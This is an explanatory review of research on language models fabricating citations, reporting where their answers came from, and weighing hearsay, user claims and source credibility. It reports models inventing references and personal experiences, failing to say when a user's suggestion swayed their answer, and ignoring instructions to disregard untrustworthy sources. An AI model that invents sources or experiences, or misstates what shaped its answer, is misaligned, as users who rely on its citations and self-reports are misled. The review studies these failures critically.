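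Newer models weren't always better. GPT-5-mini did much better than GPT-4o-mini, but Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than Haiku 3.5 at both pass marks. Naser left out the largest models and specialised reasoning models, and developers have released newer models since.

Naser also reports fabrication rates of 74.1% for requests for recent papers and 55.0% for requests for "seminal" ones. These don't fit the overall rate of 41.7%, because the average of two groups has to lie between them. Naser doesn't explain the mismatch, but the description of the method suggests a reason. The 69,557 citations come from all the responses, including those to prompts that gave the model a list of papers and told it to choose five. Choosing from a list should rarely produce a fabrication. If the total includes those choices, the table understates how often the models fabricate from memory. Only the direction of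 the comparison is safe to use. Every model did worse on recent papers, which have had less time to appear in training text.

For another 3,030 replies, Naser's prompts told the models not to cite anything, and the models gave no citations. Naser concludes that models fabricate citations because people ask for them, but the result mainly shows that the models followed the instruction. It doesn't show what they do when a user asks a question and says nothing about sources.

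### Why another audit found higher rates

Xu and colleagues tested 13 models and found that the share of invalid references ranged from 14.23% for DeepSeek V3.1 to 94.93% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B. The checking program compared only titles and accepted any that was more than 90% the same as a real one. A reference with a real title but the wrong authors would pass, so this test is closer to Naser's lower pass mark. DeepSeek V3.1's 14.2% here is almost the same as its 14.0% in the right-hand column of the table, but that may be partly luck, since the two audits asked about different subjects.

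The prompts probably explain much of the difference for other models. Each of Xu's prompts told a model to produce 10, 20 or 30 references in one of 40 fields of computer science. A model that could produce only six suitable real references would have to invent others to follow the instruction. With these prompts, 50.9% of GPT-5's references were invalid. GPT-5-mini, a smaller model from the same family, had the lowest rate in Naser's audit. Naser's prompts asked for at least eight papers but also told the models to cite only those they were confident existed. GPT-5-mini gave fewer than half as many references as DeepSeek V3.1.

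A prompt can also directly cause invalid references. Xu and colleagues found that every reference Grok 4 Fast gave in the field of artificial intelligence was invalid, and that it had made most of them by combining parts of example papers in the prompt.

In this audit too, the share of invalid references varied with publication year. It was 27.6% for references the models dated to 2000 and 98.75% for those they dated to 2025. Most of the models came out during 2025, so their training text could have included few papers from that year. Xu and colleagues describe their rates as a controlled baseline, not an estimate of what users encounter, and the same caution applies to Naser's rates.

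### Less familiar subjects

Both audits found their lowest rates in research on AI and language, at 26.6% for Naser and 28.8% for Xu and colleagues. AI researchers put much of their work online for free. Structural engineering, which had Naser's highest rate at 50.1%, relies more on subscription journals. An AI researcher who tests a model on familiar literature may therefore get too favorable an impression of it.

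Fabrication rates also vary with how well known a topic is within a field. Naser cites an experiment by Linardon and colleagues in which GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its references on major depression but 28% to 29% on less well-known conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. Naser also credits Mugaanyi and colleagues with finding rates above 80% for prompts about lower-income countries. A higher rate for those countries would fit the rest of the evidence, but the figure is doubtful because the title of the cited study describes a comparison of academic disciplines and doesn't mention countries.

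The history of a single village is a very obscure subject, and there may be only one pamphlet on it or nothing at all. But a model asked for books on it has learned from thousands of titles that begin "A History of", so it can write a plausible title even if no such book exists.

### Asking who wrote it

Agrawal and colleagues introduced a way to check a reference using only the model that produced it. They took the idea from detectives, who interview witnesses separately and ask them open questions. The checker asks the model who wrote the work, repeats the question in separate conversations and compares the answers. The model should name the same authors each time if it learned about the work in training, but will probably name different people if it made up the title.

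One of their examples is "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey". The model said this paper existed, but when they asked who wrote it, the answers included "Mark Braverman, Ankit Garg, Denis Pankratov, Omri Weinstein", "Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra, Amit Sahai" and "Anup Rao, Amir Yehudayoff". No two of these answers share a name, so the average overlap between pairs is 0%. If two answers had matched and the third had shared no names with them, the three pairs would have scored 100%, 0% and 0%, an average of 33%. The user then picks a cut-off and treats any reference with a lower average as invented.

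When GPT-4 was asked about a reference's authors, a real reference scored higher than an invented one about 88% of the time. Asking directly whether the reference existed worked about as well (89%), but for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, asking about the authors worked better. Combining the two methods worked best for all three models.

Agreement between answers doesn't prove that a reference is real, because a model can make the same reasonable guess every time. GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*, which would get a perfect score on the test because the model named Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman as its authors in all three conversations. They wrote a real book called *Introduction to Operations Research*.

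Disagreement doesn't prove that a model invented a reference either, because the model may have learned the title but not the authors' names. A real pamphlet about the village could easily fail the test.

Naser suggests comparing the answers of several models. Titles that only one model gave matched a real work 16.5% of the time, compared with 95.6% for titles that three or more gave. The gap between these figures may exaggerate the benefit, because models that choose from the same supplied list will agree on real papers. Different models also learn from much of the same text, so they are not fully independent and may all repeat a mistake that is common in it. Xu and colleagues found the same wrong title for a well-known AI paper, AugMix, in 16 conference papers. They think it may have come from a website's button for copying references.

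The same researchers asked their 13 models to judge whether 100 references from published papers were valid, as half of them were. The models were right 38% of the time on average, below the 50% expected from guessing. Claude Sonnet 4 was right on only 27 references, so it would have scored 73 with all its answers reversed. The test itself may be partly responsible for such poor results, since the researchers may have counted unreadable replies as mistakes. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that looking up a reference in a good index, when a user can, is better than asking a model.

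### Fabricated references in published work

Tests of models don't show how many fabricated references end up in papers, because people can remove them before publishing. Zhao and colleagues checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. The papers came from PubMed Central, which holds published biomedical articles, and from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host preprints (papers posted before peer review). They searched for each title in two large databases, then searched Google Scholar for the titles they hadn't found.

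Some references had no match even before people used language models to write papers, because of formatting problems or gaps in the databases. The share of these references stayed fairly steady until late 2022. Zhao and colleagues treat that share as the rate of ordinary failures and count only the increase since then. In simplified form,

fabricated share = unmatched share now − unmatched share before 2023.

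If 1.0% of references had no match in 2022 and 1.4% had none in 2025, the estimated share fabricated by language models would be 0.4%. By August 2025, the actual increase had reached 0.21% of references in bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% in arXiv and 1.91% in SSRN. The method estimates a total but can't identify which references are fabricated.

For 2025, they estimate that total at 146,932 in the four collections. Their data ends in August, so this assumes the trend continued until December. Nearly two-thirds of the estimate for August comes from PubMed Central, where they examined a 10% sample of papers.

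The total would be too high if ordinary failures had also become more common, for instance because authors now cite more works missing from the databases. It would be too low if other authors had copied many of the fabricated references, since the researchers accepted a title as real when Google Scholar showed several papers citing it. The researchers consider the total a lower bound. The link with language models has some independent support, because the parts of arXiv where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing also had higher fabrication rates (r = 0.441).

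Most of the affected papers contain only a few fabricated references, which suggests that authors accept a model's suggestions without checking each one. The researchers estimate that 78.8% of the fabricated references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, who don't systematically check reference lists. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to journal publication and found that 85.3% of the suspected fabrications remained in the published versions. That figure leaves out preprints that journals rejected.

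Xu's team used a program to search 56,381 papers from eight AI and computer-security conferences. It flagged 2,530 suspicious references, which 16 people checked by hand over about a month. They found at least one invalid reference in 604 papers. The share of papers affected averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025. Language models can't be responsible for all of these. The paper missing from the 2021 conference proceedings, for example, was cited in a 2022 security paper, before the release of ChatGPT. In the team's survey, 23 of 30 reviewers admitted they don't check references thoroughly.

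Fabricated references can also outlast the papers that first cited them. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of works that appear on Google Scholar only because other papers cite them. If developers train new models on the citing papers, the models may learn the invented titles as if they were real and repeat them consistently enough to pass Agrawal and colleagues' check.

In 2023, a US federal judge fined two lawyers whose court filing cited cases that ChatGPT had invented. They told the court that they "did not understand it was not a search engine", according to *Language Models* (2023). In April 2026, *The New York Times* reported that a leading law firm had attributed errors in a court filing to AI hallucinations.

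## What models say when asked how they knew something

A user can look up a reference but can't look up whether a model's account of how it reached an answer is true, because the account describes what happened inside the model. Researchers can test such an account when they control the conversation, since they know which text the model had and can change or remove it. They can rarely do that with training text, so they know much more about replies to "Did you get this from the document?" than about replies to "Where did you learn this?"

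### The state left behind by answering

In an experiment published in October 2026, Afendulev and colleagues looked for the information a model uses when it reports a source. They started with 155 facts, such as capitals, chemical symbols and book authors, and tested four open models with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters. Each model read a one-sentence document and answered a question. It then had to say whether its answer came from "context", meaning the document, or "knowledge", meaning what it had learned in training.

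The experiment makes use of the way models store their earlier work. For each token in a conversation, every layer of the model computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, and saves them in what engineers call the key-value cache. To process a later token, the layer computes a third list, a query, and compares it with the saved keys. It then adds up the saved values,

output = Σ aᵢvᵢ,

where vᵢ is the value saved for token i, and aᵢ is larger the better that token's key matches the query.

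A token's keys and values depend on the text before it as well as on the token itself. For example, the keys and values for "What is the capital of France?" are different after a sentence about Paris than after a sentence about snow. The cache for a question and its answer can therefore hold traces of the document that came before them, even when the wording of the question and answer is identical.

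The researchers considered three explanations for how a model reports the source of an answer. It might reread the document and check whether the answer is there. It might compare the answer with what it knows from training, so if it had answered that the capital of France is Tokyo, it would infer that the answer came from the document. Or it might use information stored in the cache while it was answering.

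To test the rereading explanation, the researchers let the model answer and then edited the document's part of the cache before asking about the source. In one example, a model follows an instruction to trust the document and answers that the capital of France is Tokyo. The researchers then delete the document or replace it with a sentence about Canada, and the model still reports "context". In the reverse test, they gave a document naming Paris as the capital to a model that had already answered "Paris" from memory, and it still reported "knowledge". The edits changed no reports in any of the four models, although the models could quote the replacement document every time.

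They then copied the cache for the question and answer from one run to another. Suppose a model answers "Paris" twice, once after reading that Paris is the capital and once after reading about snow. It reports "context" the first time and "knowledge" the second. If the first run's question-and-answer cache is copied into the second run, the model reports "context", even though its document is still about snow. Across all four models and in both directions, every report matched the run the cache came from. Both runs had the same answer, so the difference couldn't come from the model comparing that answer with what it learned in training.

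In three of the four models, copying only the question's part of the cache changed at least 75% of reports, while copying only the answer's part changed at most 3%. Much of the trace therefore seems to form while the model processes the question.

The researchers also isolated the part of the trace that matters. They averaged the difference between the values saved after a supporting document and those saved after an irrelevant one,

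d = average of (V_supporting − V_irrelevant),

and added or subtracted multiples of d in runs about other kinds of fact. At three times its normal size, this reversed between 98.9% and 100% of reports in the two smaller models. Random changes of the same size reversed at most 1.1%.

Making a similar change while the models were answering also affected their answers. When the two models were told to trust the document, the change made them switch to their own knowledge in 71% and 51% of cases. When they were warned that the document might be wrong, it made them switch to the document in 85% and 73%. The trace behind the report is therefore connected to the choice of source, but less closely than to the report itself.

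These results apply to a narrow setting. The researchers kept only runs where the model gave the expected answer and the expected report before any editing. These made up at least 92% of runs in nearly every condition, but only 81% to 82% when the smallest model read an irrelevant fact. The researchers also used only one wording of the question and gave the models only two labels to choose from. Transplants worked almost as well with Wikipedia paragraphs, where 97.2% to 100% of reports followed the cache. But Afendulev and colleagues don't claim that source reports are accurate in general, and they can't yet tell whether the trace records that the model used a document or only that a suitable one was available.

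### Detecting the source without asking

Researchers can also look for the source in the model's internal activity instead of relying on the model's own report. A probe is a small program that learns to predict something about a model from the numbers its layers produce. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained probes to tell whether a name in a model's answer came from the context or from the model's weights.

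The researchers first needed examples in which the model could get a name from only one source. They took passages from Wikipedia. Each passage ended with an incomplete sentence for the model to finish with a name. They used three prompts to test whether the model could supply that name without seeing the passage. If it could, they deleted the name from the passage so that the model had to recall it. If it couldn't, they left the name in so that the model had to read it.

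As the model wrote, the researchers recorded the list of numbers h from each layer. Their main probe calculates

p = σ(w · Σ αₗhₗ + b),

where p is the probability that the name came from the weights, αₗ is how much layer l counts, and w and b are numbers that the probe learns from examples. The function σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1.

On passages kept out of training, this probe and a slightly more complex one scored between 0.91 and 0.96, where 1 is perfect. Programs given only the text of the passages scored about 0.65 to 0.67, so some of the answers, but far from all, could be predicted from wording alone. The main probe was also right at least 92% of the time on two other sets of questions.

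Both probes did worse when the researchers paired questions that a model could answer from memory with unrelated paragraphs that happened to contain the answer word for word. The main probe's score fell to 0.72 and the more complex one's to 0.54, close to guessing. When the context and the weights could both supply an answer, the main probe attributed 87.1% of answers to the context. That figure is hard to check because either source would have produced the same words.

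Knowing which source a model used helps to predict errors. When a model needed its own knowledge but the probe indicated that it had relied on a misleading paragraph, the risk of a wrong answer was up to about 70% higher. When it needed the paragraph but relied on its own knowledge, the risk was about 30% higher. Many answers were still wrong when the model used the right source.

A company that runs a chatbot could use a probe to detect when the model is ignoring the documents it retrieves, but an ordinary user couldn't, because a probe needs access to the model's internal activity. Each model also needs its own probe, and Brink and colleagues tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on answers that were mostly short names or facts.

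### Would the answer have been different?

Suppose a user writes "I think it was 1962" and the model agrees. The agreement gives the user some independent support if the model would have said 1962 anyway, but none if it said so only because the user did. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, tested whether models can tell users which of these happened.

They define influence by taking the information away. Let aₛ be the answer that a piece of information supports, and a the model's answer when it has that information. The researchers then ask the same question four times without the information and count the number of times, c, that the model still answers aₛ. The information was influential if

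a = aₛ and c ≤ 1,

and it was not influential if

a ≠ aₛ or c ≥ 3.

They exclude cases where the model adopts the suggested answer and c is 2. In the example, the user's suggestion counts as influential if the model says 1962 at most once in four attempts without the suggestion.

By this definition, the models that Afendulev and colleagues tested were wrong to report "context" when a document named a capital they could give without it. That report would be reasonable if the user only wanted to know where the answer was written down.

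Zhou and colleagues asked eleven leading models to end each answer by naming the information it depended on, or "none". When the user's suggestion had influenced the answer, nine of the models named it only 1% to 31% of the time. GPT-5 mini named it in 71% of those cases, but also in 65% of the cases where it had made no difference. GPT-5.5 did better, naming it in 55% and 23% of cases respectively.

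Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of influential suggestions that a model credits and the share of other suggestions that it correctly leaves out. For GPT-5 mini, that is (71% + 35%) / 2, or 53%. A model that always credits the user or never does would score 50%. None of the eleven models scored above 66%.

The researchers then trained four smaller open models to report their sources more accurately, using a method they call CREDIT. A model answers a question and states what it relied on. The researchers rerun the question without the information to see whether it influenced the answer, and correct the model's statement if it was wrong. They then train the model on the corrected response, leaving its reasoning and answer unchanged. This needs no human labelling, because comparing the model's own answers is enough to identify the wrong statements.

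The table gives balanced accuracy for user suggestions, before and after training, in three of the four models.

| Model | All answers: before | All answers: after | Answers that agreed with the user: before | Answers that agreed with the user: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 49% | 86% | 49% | 77% |
| Qwen3-14B | 80% | 90% | 68% | 82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B) | 60% | 87% | 64% | 74% |

The fourth model, which is based on Llama, rose from 62% to 85% on all answers.

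The figures for all answers make the task look easier than it is. A rule that credits the user whenever the model's answer matches the user's would score between 76% and 89%, because models rarely give the same wrong answer as the user unless the user influenced them. The right-hand columns are a better guide because they include only answers that agree with the user, where the rule can score at most 50%. The trained models clearly beat the rule there, but they made many mistakes.

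After training to admit influence in its reasoning, Qwen3-8B acknowledged suggestions there with a balanced accuracy of 74%, but the score for the final answer that users see stayed at 50%. Telling the untrained model to name only information that had changed its answer raised its score by two points, to 51%.

What a model learned also depended on the kinds of information in its training. When Qwen3-8B was trained only on user suggestions, its balanced accuracy on results from software tools fell from 72% to 53%, apparently because it had learned to name either the user or nobody as the source. Training on four kinds of information fixed this and helped somewhat with other kinds, but it hardly helped with notes in the system prompt, the instructions that a developer gives a model before the user's first message. When a prompt contained two conflicting pieces of information, the three main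 models scored only 75% to 79%.

The researchers examined 100 of the remaining errors in Qwen3-8B. In 48 of 50 false credits, the model named information it hadn't needed. In 32 of 50 omissions, it presented an answer taken from the prompt as its own knowledge, which could mislead someone who asks about an unrecorded fact. If a villager mentions the flood and the model agrees that the bridge moved, but presents this as its own knowledge, the villager may mistake their own story for a second source.

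Zhou and colleagues don't claim that the trained models observe their own workings. A model might instead learn which questions it tends to know the answers to and infer its dependence from that. Their test counts only changes in short answers, so it misses information that makes a model more certain of something it would have said anyway.

### Telling its own words from the user's

In those studies, researchers ask the model about sources soon after it answers. In a longer conversation, a model may also have to track who introduced a piece of information, or it could treat its own earlier guess as something the user told it. Psychologists call this ability reality monitoring in humans. Ranjan and colleagues tested it in July 2026 with six open models from the Gemma and Llama families.

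In each trial, a model either received two words and had to copy the second, or received one word and had to generate a second. It then labeled the second word as its own or as given to it, and rated its confidence from 1 to 6.

When asked within the same trial, all six models recognised their own words every time. They were less reliable on supplied words, partly because they sometimes failed to copy them. When Gemma 3 12B did the whole task in one reply, it wrote something else for 63.2% of the supplied words. If it then called such a word its own, that answer was arguably correct.

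In the delayed version, a model worked through all its word pairs before answering any questions about where the words came from. Without feedback, the models correctly identified an average of 38.5% of their own words and 76.3% of the supplied ones. They may have been guessing "supplied" more often rather than remembering supplied words better. Overall, they labelled about 69% of the words as supplied and were correct about 57% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. One version of Gemma 3 27B labelled all its own words as supplied in 376 of 400 runs.

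To separate memory from such preferences, the researchers calculated

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of its own words that a model called its own, F is the share of supplied words that it called its own, and z converts each share to a position on a bell curve. A model that can't tell the words apart has a d′ of zero, whichever label it prefers. Most of the models were close to zero. Llama 3.3 70B was the exception, at about 2.0 in the shorter test and 1.6 in the longer one.

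Telling the models after each reply whether they were right brought the averages to 56.7% for their own words and 56.5% for supplied ones. This feedback didn't help every model, and Gemma 3 12B began to swap the two categories.

In the delayed test, a model's confidence did not help identify its mistakes. Within a run, confidence in correct and incorrect judgments differed by an average of 0.001 points on the six-point scale. Confidence depended far more on which model was answering. People doing similar word tasks can also be as sure of a false source as of a true one.

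The delayed results may partly reflect how the researchers ran the models. They left the maximum context length at the software's default. If that was too short for a whole conversation, the earliest word pairs would have dropped out of the context and the models could only have guessed about them. The task is also artificial, and remembering who supplied a single word may be harder than remembering who told a story. A user in a long conversation can scroll up to check who said something.

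### "Where did you learn that in training?"

All of these tests concern text in the current conversation. The cache that Afendulev and colleagues edited holds no record of training, so a model could correctly report that an answer came from its own knowledge and still be unable to name the book or website it learned the answer from.

Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, found that a model's internal activity can show roughly when it learned something. They took facts about 16,000 famous people, replaced the names with random strings of letters, and trained a 1-billion-parameter model on them in six stages. A probe could tell names learned in the first stage from names learned in the last with more than 90% accuracy.

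With further training, the model could report this information itself, naming the right stage for about 80% of names that the researchers had left out of that training. After 30 more passes through all the data mixed together, the probe was still right about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The trace seems to reflect both how recently and how much the model trained on a name. When the researchers repeated an early training stage at the end, the names from that stage looked like the most recent ones. Extra training on names also made them look more recent. The trace may be related to the familiarity features that Ferrando's team found, because the difference in activity between names the model had trained on and names it hadn't also put the six stages in the right order.

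The date when a model learned a fact wouldn't identify the source document. At best, a model with suitable training could report that it learned the fact late in training. A common fact may not even have a clear date, since it can appear throughout the training text.

Researchers have also tried to detect whether a model trained on a particular document. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, compared a model's internal activity with and without a passage in its context. For each layer, they measured the shift

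(h_with − h_without) · v,

where the h terms are the layer's activity in the two cases and v is a direction along which the shift varies a lot between passages. A program used these shifts to separate passages the model had trained on from passages it hadn't. Across nine models, it scored between 0.71 and 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Methods that used only how predictable the text was to the model scored between 0.55 and 0.60.

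These scores may be weaker evidence about training than they seem. The "trained on" passages came from Wikipedia before March 2017 and the others from after February 2018, but the models came out in 2024 and could easily have trained on both. The program may partly have detected the age of the text. The method also failed on another collection of passages. Even if it worked perfectly, someone would have to supply the document first, and Yu and colleagues stress that it doesn't show whether the model used that document for a particular answer.

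These results suggest that when a model says "I read it in an encyclopaedia", it is usually reconstructing a likely source rather than retrieving a record of one. This is an inference from how models are trained and from tests of related abilities; the studies did not measure it directly. A model can produce such a claim just by writing what people usually say about that kind of fact. For example, it may name a film database as its source for a film's running time because running times often appear there.

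The reconstruction may still be useful, because the film database probably does list the running time and the user can check it there. A model may also have learned a source along with a fact, as it does with famous quotations, or have been trained specifically to cite documents. But the reply "I learned this during training" is easier to defend than the name of a website, although it gives the user nothing to check.

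### Claims of personal experience, relatives and elders

People often support what they know by saying "I saw it", "my grandmother told me" or "the elders say so". Models can write the same sentences, but apparently no one has published a measurement of how often they cite personal experience, a relative or an elder as the source of a fact, or of how often such a claim has any basis.

The closest evidence comes from research on models that talk as though they were human. Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, tested four models from 2024 for 14 such behaviours, including claims to be a person or to have a body. Another model played the user in 960 conversations with each of the four, and three more models judged the replies. In one example, the user feels anxious at parties and asks how the model copes. The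 model replies that it has found deep breaths helpful and sometimes steps outside for a few minutes.

The advice may be sound, but the experience behind it is invented. A reader could give it extra weight, as they would advice from a friend who had tried it. In more than half of the conversations where they occurred, most of these behaviours appeared only after the first reply, so a test with a single question would miss those cases.

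The study can't supply the missing figure for sources, because the researchers counted claims models made about themselves and didn't ask them to justify facts about the world. They also wrote their opening questions to draw out human-like behaviour, for example by asking what the model had enjoyed doing as a child. A model that invents a childhood when asked about one may not cite it as evidence for a fact, such as the date of a flood.

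A language model could pick up the wording of personal testimony from its training text. Many people begin a piece of local history online with "my grandfather always said", and a model trained on their posts may begin a similar story that way. The sentence would read as testimony even though no grandfather said it. The phrase "Wororra elders say" can have a real source, because Sam Woolagoodja and others did speak to people who wrote their words down. A model might repeat one of those accounts correctly or attach the phrase to something no elder said, and the user would need to check with the archive or the community to tell which.

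In a fairly simple direct test, researchers could ask models about remedies, place names and village history, follow up with "How do you know?", and count the replies that mention a relative, an elder or a memory. They could ask the same questions both with a villager's account in the context, when "a villager told me" would be true, and without one, when that reply would be made up.

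## How models treat hearsay, tradition and a user's own testimony

After a villager tells a model about the bridge, the model has to estimate how reliable the account is. People do the same whenever they pass on something they did not see, and their wording often shows how much they trust it.

### Words that say how a speaker knows

An evidential marker is a word or word ending that shows how the speaker knows something. In English, "I saw them move the bridge" presents the event as a memory, "they must have moved the bridge" presents it as an inference, and "apparently they moved the bridge" often presents it as someone else's report. English speakers can also leave the marker out, as in "they moved the bridge", which doesn't show whether the speaker was there.

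In Turkish, the verb itself usually shows how the speaker knows about a past event. *Köprüyü taşıdılar* and *köprüyü taşımışlar* both mean "they moved the bridge", but traditional grammars explain that a speaker uses the first if she saw it happen and the second if she heard about it or inferred it from traces. Linguists call the endings -DI and -mIş, with capitals for the letters that vary from verb to verb. The rule isn't strict, and linguists disagree about whether -DI itself means that the speaker was a witness or is a past tense that listeners tend to understand that way.

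Karakaş and Şimşek (2026) tested whether the choice of ending also depends on how much people trust the source in *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*. They asked 75 native speakers to supply the last word of sentences such as "According to the municipality's SMS alert, the water ..." and "According to the lady next door, the water ...". The speaker did not witness the event in either case. If the endings only separated witnessed events from reported ones, people would use each ending equally often after both sources.

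When the source was trusted, 48.5% of the answers ended in -DI and 23.1% in -mIş. When it was less trusted, 36.5% ended in -DI and 33.9% in -mIş. Among answers with either ending, the share of -DI fell from 67.7% to 51.8%, so people committed themselves less when they trusted the source less.

The researchers then gave ten models 200 sentences of this kind and asked for the missing word in three ways. The first prompt asked for a suitable verb, the second asked for a word in the past tense, and the third offered a -DI form as option A and a -mIş form as option B. The table shows by how many points the share of -DI fell when the source was less trusted. A negative number means the share rose, whereas people used -DI less.

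| | Any verb | Past tense | Choice of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 15.9 | not tested | not tested |
| Gemma 3 27B | 9.6 | 13.4 | 12.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B, tuned on Turkish | 6.9 | 2.2 | 16.0 |
| Orbita | −14.0 | 18.1 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 5.7 | −3.2 | 4.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, tuned on Turkish astrology | −20.4 | −9.7 | 10.9 |

Many of these differences could be chance. With the first prompt, no model gave a usable ending in more than 64.5% of its replies, and one model gave none. Three models showed statistically significant shifts with that prompt, one of them in the wrong direction, but the tests counted three repeats of each sentence as if they were separate evidence. With the second prompt, only Gemma 3's shift was significant. With the third, no shift was significant after correction for the number of models.

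Karakaş and Şimşek conclude that people and models clearly differ. That seems right for most of the ten models, but the accuracy scores overstate the gap. They counted -DI as correct after a trusted source and -mIş as correct after a less trusted one, and the best model scored 58%, not far above guessing. By the same measure, people would have scored (67.7% + 48.2%) / 2, or about 58% too. The stronger evidence is that a model such as Orbita can reverse its behaviour when the prompt changes. But the people saw only one version of the task, so we don't know how consistent they would have been across versions.

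### How much hearsay moves a model

A verb ending shows how a speaker presents a report, but not how much the report changed her mind. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, October 2026) measures that change in models. Each item has a short scene and a statement about it. The model then reads one more sentence, which an existing collection of such items labels as making the statement more or less likely. That sentence follows either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". Each time, the model gives the probability that the statement is true.

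The main measure is

s = (p₊ − p₋) / 2,

where p₊ is the probability after the supporting sentence and p₋ the probability after the opposing one. If these are 80% and 30%, s is 25 points. A model that ignored the new sentences would score zero.

Most of the models gave a sentence less weight when it was presented as hearsay than when it was presented as fact, but they still gave it a good deal. Across 15 combinations of model and settings, s ranged from 16.1 to 28.9 points when the sentence was presented as fact. Presenting it as hearsay reduced s in 13 of them by 2.0 to 8.9 points, or 11% to 37%. For GPT-6.1 Sol, s fell by 5.4 points from 25.3, and for Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 3.1 points from 22.0. gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5-4B showed no clear reduction.

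Hearsay also made models more likely to shift their probabilities in the wrong direction. For OLMo 2, the share of such shifts rose from 16.3% to 22.1%. One item describes two college football players during a game, then adds the claim that the players are all ten years old. When the claim was presented as fact, one Gemma 4 model's probability for the statement it was judging fell from 80% to 0%. When "someone said" it, the probability rose to 100%. There was good reason to doubt the rumour, but doubting it should have left the probability near 80%. Jhang suggests that models may have learned from conversation that making a point of saying "someone said" hints that the speaker doesn't believe the claim.

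The way of asking made a difference too. In another version, the model listed five estimates with weights, and Jhang took the weighted average,

p = Σ wₖpₖ / Σ wₖ.

In one case, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave 15%, 20%, 12%, 25% and 8%, with weights of 0.25, 0.25, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.10, for a weighted average of about 17%. Asking for five numbers reduced extreme answers. OLMo 2 gave a probability of at most 5% or at least 95% in 42.0% of cases when asked for one number, but in only 4.9% when asked for five. However, it also responded much less to evidence, with its s for facts falling from 20.0 to 6.3 points. For GPT-6.1 Sol, s fell only from 25.3 to 22.8, and for Claude Sonnet 5.5 it hardly changed.

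For OLMo 2, asking for five numbers instead of one reduced s more than twice as much as turning a fact into hearsay did. When someone asks a small model how likely the villagers' story is, the answer may depend more on the requested format than on who told the story.

Jhang doesn't claim that any model discounts hearsay too much or too little, because the collection gives only which way each sentence should move a judgment, not how far. The experiment also used only an anonymous "someone" as the source, and models might discount the account of a grandmother who watched the work from the riverbank differently. The phrase "something else you learned" also suggests that the sentence is true.

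### When the user is the source

In a conversation, the "someone" is often the user or a relative of the user. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, tested how the wording of such claims affects models. They took 3,462 facts, replaced each with a false version such as "the capital of France is London", and worded it in 19 ways. They then asked two questions, whether Paris is the capital and whether London is. A model followed the user if it answered no to the first and yes to the second, and followed its own knowledge if it did the reverse. The researchers calculated

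context-following rate = C / (C + M),

where C is the number of times a model followed the user and M the number of times it followed what it had learned in training.

Their analysis covers 16 models with between 1 billion and 30 billion parameters. "According to the World Factbook" was among the most persuasive wordings, and "My brother believes the capital of France is London" was among the least. "I've heard that" did not differ significantly from average. These results seem like a reasonable response to evidence, but the models were also unusually persuaded by wordings that give no grounds for the claim, such as commands ("Remember that London is the capital of France") and addressing the model like a small child ("Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London"). If models treat local history the same way, a villager who says "Remember that they moved the bridge" may persuade a model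 more easily than one who says "My grandmother believes they moved it", even though only the second gives a source.

In the Llama and Gemma families, larger models followed the false claims less often. Du and colleagues speculate that larger models store more knowledge, so their answers are harder to change. If so, size may not help with the bridge, because even a large model has no stored knowledge of it.

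### Institutions, repetition and popularity

A model with web search may also have to choose between documents that disagree. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, 2026) tested 13 open models with invented sources, so that the reputation of a real newspaper or website couldn't influence the result. The models preferred information from governments and newspapers over information from individuals and social media. Repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse this preference. Schuster's proposed method cut the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences.

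Repeated accounts are good evidence only when they are independent, as Vansina argued about oral tradition. Suppose a village story about a bridge starts at even odds, and each villager is three times as likely to tell it if it is true as if it is false. One account raises the probability to 3 / (3 + 1), or 75%. Three independent accounts raise it to 27 / (27 + 1), or about 96%. If the second and third villagers are only repeating the first, the probability should stay at 75%. A model that treats every repetition as independent would reach 96% after reading one family's story on three websites.

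Popularity can mislead in a similar way. Jhang describes a large test from 2026 by Ashkinaze and colleagues, in which models were close to chance at telling reliable sources from unreliable ones and relied about twice as much on a source's popularity as on its reliability. This result could be consistent with the preference for institutions, since a model may favour newspapers over social media without knowing which newspapers make fewer mistakes. Popularity is an especially poor guide to local history, because a careful parish archive may have only a few readers a year.

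A model that prefers good sources may still rely on bad ones. For *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) invented government agencies, crimes and disasters and had a model write documents about them in the styles of encyclopaedias, newspapers, Reddit, the anonymous forum 4chan, fan fiction and unattributed conspiracy pages. In the first task, the only document that answered the question was in the style of 4chan, fan fiction or a conspiracy page. The models had instructions to ignore untrustworthy sources and say "I don't know" if they weren't confident. OpenAI's o3 still answered at least 99% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, but answered in 37.3% of cases when the source was 4chan and 71.3% when it was fan fiction.

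In the second task, the models also had a reputable document that contradicted the bad one. o3's error rate fell to 8% or less for all but one pair of sources. It could evidently tell better sources from worse ones when it had both, but it used a bad source when it had nothing else. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the same problem when writing summaries. In one case, it wrote that a piece of fan fiction was not a factual source, then included the story's invented "Climate Resilience Grant Program" in its summary. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

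### Three replies to the villagers

The villagers' story is often the only account a model has, much like the single document in Ahdritz and Kleiman's first task. The model might accept the story, dismiss it because no web page records it, or attribute it to the villagers.

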